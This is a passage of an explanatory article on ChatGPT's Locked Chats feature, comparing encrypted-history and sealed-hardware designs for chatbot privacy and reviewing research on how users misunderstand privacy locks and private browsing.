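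Locked Chats arrived 11 months later with neither kind of encryption. The closest thing OpenAI has announced is Private Safety Processing, which is for businesses that build its models into their own software through its API. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed the system for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers.

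OpenAI's existing safety checks for these customers look at each interaction separately, so they can miss someone who repeatedly probes the safeguards or spreads a dangerous project over several accounts. Private Safety Processing automatically compares related interactions. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in an option still under development in August, on OpenAI's servers under keys the customer controls. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity but doesn't see the text. The customer can investigate the alert and decide whether to show OpenAI anything.

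The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for human review because the law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers in August and planned to begin a wider release, with a technical white paper, in September. It isn't clear whether the company kept to that schedule. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层,在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thought the design entirely feasible but hard to verify. He noted that no system can detect a pattern over time without retaining some information.

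This approach would be awkward to extend to ChatGPT's ordinary users. When a bank employee triggers an alert, the bank's security team can read the conversation and investigate, but if only Nora has the key to her chats, no one else can investigate an alert she triggers.

OpenAI is still working on this kind of encryption. Sai Deep Tetali leads its Private Stack team, which builds privacy technology for its most advanced models. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and safety checks can support each other, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

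### Why a chatbot is harder to encrypt than a messenger

When Leah messages her sister on Signal, Signal only has to deliver the message, so it never needs the key. When she asks ChatGPT which cheeses are safe in pregnancy, the model turns her words into numbers and calculates a reply from them, which it can't do with scrambled text. OpenAI runs the model, so it is the recipient of her message, and end-to-end encryption would still let it read what she wrote.

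Cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it, but their methods are far too slow for a model of ChatGPT's size. A user could also run a model on their own laptop, which would keep the whole conversation there, but the model would have to be much smaller than the ones OpenAI runs in its data centres. To protect conversations with a large model, OpenAI would have to either encrypt them after answering or run the model inside a machine it can't look into.

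### Encrypting only the history

The simpler design encrypts chats for storage after OpenAI's servers have answered in the usual way. Nora's phone creates a random key and keeps it. When she asks about her biopsy, OpenAI's servers process the readable question and send back an answer. Her phone then encrypts the question and answer and sends them to OpenAI for storage, and OpenAI discards the readable version. When she reopens the chat, her phone downloads the encrypted copy and decrypts it.

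If a chat were encrypted so that OpenAI couldn't read it, a hacker who copied OpenAI's database would get nothing useful from it, and neither would a court that ordered OpenAI to produce old conversations. In the Times case, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations that were between one and three years old.

But OpenAI would still see every question as it came in. It would also see old ones again, because a model needs the earlier part of a conversation to continue it. If Nora returned to the chat after six months and asked about a new symptom, her phone would have to send the biopsy discussion back to OpenAI in readable form.

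Nora would also have to trust OpenAI to discard the text each time. A court could order OpenAI to keep it, as one did in May 2025 with chats that users had deleted. Such an order would expose only what she wrote or reopened afterward, which is much less than her whole history.

### Answering inside sealed hardware

The more ambitious design also protects the text while the model reads it. It depends on a feature of some processors called a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works when the model runs on graphics chips, as large models do. For Nora, it would go roughly like this:

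1. A server starts the model inside the sealed area. The processor encrypts that area's memory with keys that the server's operating system never gets.
2. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Nora's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software. If someone at OpenAI had added a line that copied conversations, the fingerprint would be different and the phone would refuse to send anything.
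4. The phone encrypts her question so that only the sealed area can decrypt it.
5. The model answers. The connections between the processor and the graphics chips are encrypted too, so nobody can read the text on the way.
6. The server sends back an encrypted answer and erases the question.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports that the encrypted link slows a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

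The fingerprint proves that the server is running a particular version of the software, but somebody independent has to read that version and confirm that it doesn't leak data. They have to do this again after every update, and OpenAI changes ChatGPT constantly.

The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called *TEE.fail*. Recent server chips always scramble the same data in the same way, so someone watching the traffic to and from memory can recognise repetitions and eventually work out secrets. The researchers watched this traffic with a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an account that describes the attack as cheap, simple and taking three minutes, although the attacker must also have taken control of the operating system.

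The attack can extract the keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could then run an AI model with no protection while the attestation still looked valid. Nora's phone would accept the signature and send her question to a machine where anyone with access could read it.

Fitting a device to a memory slot requires physical access to the server. The people who run the data centre can get that access most easily, and they are among those the design is supposed to keep out. The *Crypto x AI* survey therefore concludes that users have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says users must also trust the chip manufacturer, the network operators and the abuse-monitoring system, and argues that sealed hardware can't offer the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption. That seems right, but sealed hardware would still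 be a large improvement for Nora, because reading her chat would take a physical attack on a server instead of a database query.

### Memory, search and a lost key

ChatGPT can search Nora's history today because OpenAI's servers store readable text. If OpenAI held only encrypted text, her phone would need to download the history and build its own search index. That would be manageable for a few hundred chats but slower on a new device.

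Memory would also have to move to her phone, which could keep an encrypted list of facts about her and send the relevant ones with each question. In the history-only design, OpenAI would see those facts whenever her phone sent them. In the sealed design, the server could read and use them, then delete them. Neither design would protect information that ChatGPT sends elsewhere, so if it searched the web for a specialist in her type of cancer, the search engine would receive the query.

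For most people, the biggest change would be that OpenAI couldn't reset a lost key. If OpenAI kept a copy for emergencies, it could read the chats. Nora could keep the key on two devices or print a recovery code, but if she lost all of them, she would lose the chats too.

Users of Locked Chats already accept similar limits on search, Memory and recovery. Encrypting the stored copy of locked chats would therefore add few new restrictions for them. OpenAI would lose more, because it couldn't later train on those chats or review them.

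### Services that already do this

Proton, the Swiss company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, offers the history-only design in its chatbot, Lumo. Proton calls its storage "zero-access encryption", meaning that it can't read saved chats. While Lumo is answering, users depend on Proton's promise not to log or train on what they write. TechRadar's *Proton makes its Lumo privacy-first ChatGPT alternative a lot more powerful* notes that Proton has kept such promises in the past. Lumo launched in July 2025, and Lumo 2.0 has since added memory and image generation, as 9to5Mac's *Proton launches Lumo 2.0 with image generation, memory, private web search, more* reports. According to TechRadar, Lumo's better models are approaching the previous generation of leading ones. So encrypted history doesn't rule out memory or a reasonably capable chatbot.

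Apple uses sealed servers for Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It launched the system in 2024 on its own hardware and in its own data centres. Apple later announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud with NVIDIA chips, the first time the system had left Apple's buildings. For the new Siri, Apple aims to use the phone first, then its own servers, and Google's only when necessary. 9to5Mac (2026) considers the Google route the hardest to keep private. *TEE.fail* showed that it matters who guards the building, and on this route Apple no longer does.

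Outsiders have checked parts of Apple's system. Apple (2026) published a report involving the accountants Ernst & Young on its controls over the provisioning system for these servers, covering the year to April 2026. That is narrower than an audit of everything the servers do with a request. Apple also pays researchers who find flaws. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a software company's blog post, describes a flaw for which Apple reportedly paid $150,000. The attestation proved which software a server had installed, but didn't cover certain configuration files that could change afterwards. If that account is accurate, a phone could have approved a server whose settings nobody had checked. *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that Apple's and Google's private clouds both have design flaws that could undermine their privacy, and that other companies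 can't adopt them because the technology is closed.

Meta, which has at least as many users as OpenAI, has built something very close to what Altman described in August 2025. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) set out a sealed-hardware system for AI features. On 13 May 2026 Meta began releasing Incognito Chat, an encrypted temporary chat that uses this system for private conversations with Meta's AI assistant. According to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026), Meta doesn't save these chats, their messages disappear by default, and Meta says that even it can't see them.

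Nora would also need a history, since she wants to compare this biopsy with the next one. Confer, a chatbot created by Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, combines the two designs by encrypting saved chats with keys that stay on the user's devices and running its models in sealed hardware. Confer is much smaller than ChatGPT, but it shows that a chatbot service can store chats it cannot read.

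### The case for letting OpenAI read chats

OpenAI's ability to read conversations sometimes protects people. Its reviewers can read a flagged chat to judge whether someone is writing a thriller or planning a shooting. If they received only the words "violence, high severity", they would have to guess.

OpenAI might also miss dangers that emerge slowly. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers this risk serious enough to require business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Gogia said the disagreement is about who holds the evidence. Anthropic wants enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI would leave the text with the customer and keep only the alert.

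The police would also lose evidence. They could no longer use a warrant to get a suspect's old conversations from OpenAI, or those of someone who had disappeared or died without sharing their passcode. In some of those cases, the user would have wanted the police to read the conversations.

One reply is that encrypted chats can still be checked automatically. In either design, software can examine a question while the model is answering it, and ChatGPT can refuse to help or suggest a crisis line without telling anyone. In the most serious cases, a sealed system could also release a flagged passage for a reviewer to judge, while keeping the rest of Nora's chats private. This may be what Stuckey had in mind.

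However, once such an exit exists to report threats to life, a government may ask OpenAI to widen it to include evidence of drug use or illegal protest. Attestation offers some protection, because OpenAI couldn't widen the exit without changing the software's fingerprint, which outsiders could notice. OpenAI may not want to publish its misuse detector, since people would study it to get around it, but it could publish only the code that controls what may leave the sealed area. Inspectors could then confirm that the detector can send out only a category, a severity and, in specified emergencies, a passage of text, though they still couldn't tell how often it raises a false alarm.

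The objection about police evidence is harder to answer, because some of that evidence would be lost. Investigators would still have the suspect's devices, account details from OpenAI and whatever other people knew, which is roughly what they have when a suspect uses Signal. But stored conversations can also be stolen. Stuckey called OpenAI "one of the most targeted organizations in the world", and a single theft of its chat history could expose more private lives than any search warrant.

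Encrypting only the stored history of locked chats would carry less of those risks than encrypting every ChatGPT conversation at once, because OpenAI could still check each message as it arrived. OpenAI could no longer go back and read the chats months later, which is also what a hacker or a court would want to do.

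## Whether users will take the lock for more than it is

Nora locked her chat to keep it from her brother. If she thinks the lock also keeps it from OpenAI, she may add details she would otherwise leave out, such as her doctor's name or a photo of the whole biopsy report. She would then be safer from her brother, but more of her private information would be exposed if a contractor, a hacker or a court got hold of the chat.

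Reviewers of the feature have come close to raising this worry. TechRadar wrote that the PIN keeps conversations from "curious eyes" but doesn't change what happens to the data. McNeal thought readers should know that locked chats are not end-to-end encrypted. Neither warning would be much use unless some people expected more from a lock.

No study of Locked Chats seems to exist yet, less than seven weeks after the launch. The best available evidence concerns similar features and people's beliefs about chatbots in general.

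### What people get wrong about private browsing

The closest precedent is the private mode in web browsers, which Chrome calls Incognito. When someone closes a private window, the browser deletes its record of the pages they visited, so the next person at the computer can't look them up. The visit is still visible to the websites, and may be visible to an employer or internet provider.

In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu, Gupta and colleagues tested whether browsers' own explanations make this clear. They showed each of 460 Americans one of 13 explanations of private mode and asked what would happen in 20 situations. Twelve came from real browsers, rebranded for an invented browser called Onyx, and the thirteenth was a deliberately vague text about protecting privacy. For some of the questions, the table shows how many people answered wrongly about private mode and about ordinary browsing.

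| | Wrong about ordinary browsing | Wrong about private mode |
|---|---|---|
| Does the history menu list the pages visited? | 1% | 5% |
| Can Google link searches to a user who is logged in? | 2% | 56% |
| Can an employer track browsing on its own network? | 1% | 37% |
| Can the government track browsing? | 4% | 23% |
| Can the internet provider track browsing? | 3% | 22% |

Nearly everyone understood what private mode does on the computer itself, but many assumed it had the same effect elsewhere. The question about Google is the most relevant to Nora because it concerns someone signed in to an account with the company that keeps the record. Most of those who got it wrong reasoned that if the browser saved no searches, Google wouldn't either. Another 77 people thought private mode would also remove what had already been logged. Leah would make a similar mistake if she expected the lock to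 erase what ChatGPT already remembered about her pregnancy.

The real explanations helped surprisingly little. On the 14 questions whose answers didn't depend on the browser, people who read the vague text averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 11.1 for Chrome's current desktop text and 11.3 for its previous one. No other explanation did significantly better than the vague one. The participants also paid more attention than most users would, because the researchers had asked them to read the text before going on.

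Chrome's newer text listed what the browser wouldn't save and who might still see the user's activity. The researchers thought this format was clearer than phrases such as "tracking protection", according to the University of Chicago, where several of them worked. Miranda Wei, one of the researchers, said private modes leave "a data trail that you might think is private".

Misleading wording can still undermine a good list of limits. In *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018), 17 of 25 participants called the phrase "browse privately" misleading, even though Chrome used it just above its list of limits. Seventeen also wanted browsers to name everyone who could get past the protection, not just some of them. The participants had already learned how private mode works, and they averaged 6.31 out of 7 on a quiz about it. So people can understand the limits once someone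 explains them properly.

### The lawsuit over Incognito

In June 2020, Chrome users sued Google for at least $5 billion, arguing that it kept collecting their data in Incognito mode through the advertising and analytics tools that many websites use. Google answered that the Incognito page warned users that websites might still see their activity. In August 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for Google without a trial, because Google had never explicitly told users that it collected their data in private mode.

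In a 2021 email that emerged in the case, Google's marketing chief, Lorraine Twohill, told the chief executive that Incognito was "not truly private" and that Google therefore had to describe it in "fuzzy, hedging language".

The two sides settled in December 2023 and filed the terms the following April. Google agreed to delete or de-identify billions of records of private browsing and to describe its data collection more clearly. For five years, it also had to keep Incognito's default block on third-party cookies, small files that let other companies follow a user from site to site. Users received no damages but remained free to sue individually.

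The Chrome text that did well in Wu's experiment named websites, employers and internet providers as possible observers, but not Google, which has since added itself to the Incognito page. OpenAI has been more open from the start, but even the overview on its help page has no sentence as plain as "OpenAI can still read this chat". Users have to work that out from its list of limits.

### When more control leads people to reveal more

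Misunderstanding the lock does more harm if it changes what people write. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein ran three experiments on a related question, whether a feeling of control makes people reveal more.

In one experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University answered personal questions for a profile on a new campus website. The researchers told one group that they would publish every profile, and the other that they would publish a random half. The second group was half as likely to have its profiles published but answered fewer of the sensitive questions, apparently because its members had less say over whether their answers would appear.

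In another experiment, researchers asked people about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some participants could tick a box to decide whether the researchers could publish their answers. They answered more of the sensitive questions than participants without that choice, and most then gave permission, so having the control left them more exposed than they would have been without it.

A lock could have the same effect on Nora, because it gives her some control over who opens the chat on her phone but none over what OpenAI does with it. However, the box in the experiment controlled publication itself, and the participants were answering a researcher's questions rather than asking for help with their own problems. No large independent replication seems to exist, so the size of the effect is uncertain even in its original setting.

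Evidence from Facebook fits the same pattern. For *Silent Listeners* (2013), Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Acquisti followed about 5,000 Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon from 2005 to 2011. Over much of that time, the users showed less to strangers but more to their friends, and so more to Facebook, which could see whatever they showed their friends. The study couldn't show that privacy controls caused this, since Facebook changed a great deal in those years.

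### What chatbot users believe

A lock is less likely to mislead ChatGPT users who already assume that OpenAI can read their chats. A survey of 300 American ChatGPT users suggests that many have doubts about privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and that respondents, on average, disagreed that their own conversations would remain private.

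Despite those doubts, 47% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions. This somewhat weakens the worry about the lock, because people who already tell ChatGPT about their illnesses have less left to hold back. But the survey asked which subjects people discussed, not how much detail they gave. Nora could discuss biopsies without mentioning her own, and a lock might persuade her to upload her biopsy report.

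Other research suggests that people share less. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which people rarely told chatbots about their health or personal beliefs, or anything tied to their identity. If that is more accurate, a lock could change their behaviour more.

Tran's team also asked participants to judge invented cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Participants were more comfortable if they had given consent, or if the conversations were anonymous or had personal details removed. Their comfort did not differ detectably between sharing with a hospital and sharing with a large technology company. People may therefore pay more attention to safeguards than to who receives the data. A PIN looks like a safeguard, but it does not ask for consent, make conversations anonymous or remove personal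 details.

People can also doubt that a chat is private without knowing what happens to it. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women about using chatbots for questions on sexual and reproductive health, as Leah did. All were unsure what the companies did with their data. Fifteen believed a company would probably keep copies of conversations they had deleted, which is more pessimistic than OpenAI's account of its normal practice. One thought she would have to ask the chatbot to delete a conversation, and didn't trust it to comply. A group this small can't show how common these beliefs are, but people who hold them seem unlikely to trust a four-digit PIN to keep the company out.

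*Beyond PII* (2025) describes earlier research which found that few people used chatbots' privacy controls and many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do. Users with these misunderstandings might easily assume that locking a chat keeps it out of training.

Some users don't realise that people may read their conversations. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user of Google's chatbot, then called Bard, who had seen its notice about human reviewers and advised others not to enter anything private. Other users pointed out that ChatGPT had no such notice.

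*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek early this year and found that Gemini, Bard's successor, was still the only one that warned users about human review in the interface itself. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that chatbots feel intimate to use while their terms give companies broad rights over what people write, so some users reveal too much "under false assumptions". He cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. He was writing seven months before Locked Chats appeared, but a PIN could lead users to reveal even more, because it makes a chat feel more private without changing those terms.

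### What users see when they lock a chat

Nora can lock a chat without visiting OpenAI's help page, so what she learns about the lock's limits depends mostly on what the app shows her when she locks it.

It isn't clear how much the confirmation screen explains. The best clue is the app text that Android Authority found in August. The answers the site quoted didn't cover training, retention or encryption, though OpenAI may have added these topics before the launch.

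OpenAI's announcement on X didn't mention retention or training either. In it, OpenAI invited users to move chats into "a protected space" and explained one limit on Memory. Its release note that day did cover both, but far fewer people probably read release notes than notice a new menu item.

The name could also mislead WhatsApp users, because WhatsApp calls its folder for hidden conversations "Locked chats". WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end whether or not the user locks them, so the company can't read what is in that folder. Someone used to this could reasonably expect that OpenAI can't read locked ChatGPT conversations either.

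In other ways, Nora is less likely to be misled than the people in Wu's experiment. OpenAI didn't call its feature "private" or "incognito", and "locked" describes fairly well what happens on her phone. She also knows she is writing to ChatGPT, so she can hardly think her words never reach OpenAI, whereas someone browsing in a private window may not know that Google has tools on the page. But 56% of Wu's participants were wrong about searches made while logged in to Google, where the company's involvement was just as obvious. So I expect many ChatGPT users to make the same mistake about a locked chat, though probably fewer than half.

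### Why a modest lock may still be worth having

The people who asked OpenAI for this feature mostly wanted protection from people around them. Some of Wu's participants used private browsing for the same reason. Twenty-seven mentioned sharing a device, and 47 were thinking of a thief, a friend borrowing the device, or someone finding it after they lost it.

Writing more in a locked chat isn't necessarily a mistake either. *Feature Request* suggests a lock could help people "feel more comfortable using ChatGPT for personal topics". If worry about her brother seeing her chats had kept Nora from asking about a lump, the lock might get her to a doctor sooner. Christakis counts both this kind of self-censorship and revealing too much as harms.

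A rough calculation shows when the lock leaves her better off. Suppose she would write 10 private details in a regular chat and 14 in a locked one. Let b be the expected harm per detail from her brother, and c the expected harm per detail from everyone who could get the chat through OpenAI. If the lock always keeps her brother out, her expected harm changes from 10b + 10c to 14c, so she is better off if c is less than two and a half times b.

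For someone with a nosy family, b is probably larger, since relatives look through phones fairly often and a contractor is unlikely to open any particular chat. For someone who lives alone and never lends out a phone, b is close to zero, and the extra four details leave that person worse off unless they lead to a better answer. Tom has the most to lose from a misunderstanding, because his employer can get his locked chats from the logs and has a reason to want them.

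OpenAI could reduce the misunderstanding without weakening the lock. The confirmation screen could say:

- People using your device or account need your PIN to open this chat.
- OpenAI can still read it, and may train on it if your settings allow.
- Your employer or university may be able to get a copy if you use its workspace.
- A court can order OpenAI to hand it over.

This would name the main parties who can get past the PIN, as participants in the private-browsing research wanted. It would also reach people as they decide what to write. But the best text in Wu's experiment raised the average score by less than one question out of 14, so many users would probably still misunderstand the lock even with a better screen.

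Christakis also doubts that warnings are enough while a product keeps encouraging people to confide in it. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, separate personalisation, strict limits on retention, as little human review as possible and stronger encryption. A hopeful user might expect something close to this from a locked chat. Locked Chats provides part of the separate personalisation but none of the rest. Adding just the ban on training would make one common assumption about the lock true, which should work better than trying to correct it.

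Researchers could fairly easily measure how common the misunderstanding is by repeating Wu's experiment with ChatGPT's confirmation screen and asking people whether OpenAI, an employer or a court could still get a locked chat. It would be harder to learn whether the lock makes people reveal more. OpenAI released the feature gradually, so if it chose the first users at random, it could compare what they wrote with what everyone else wrote, but it would have to analyse locked chats to do so.
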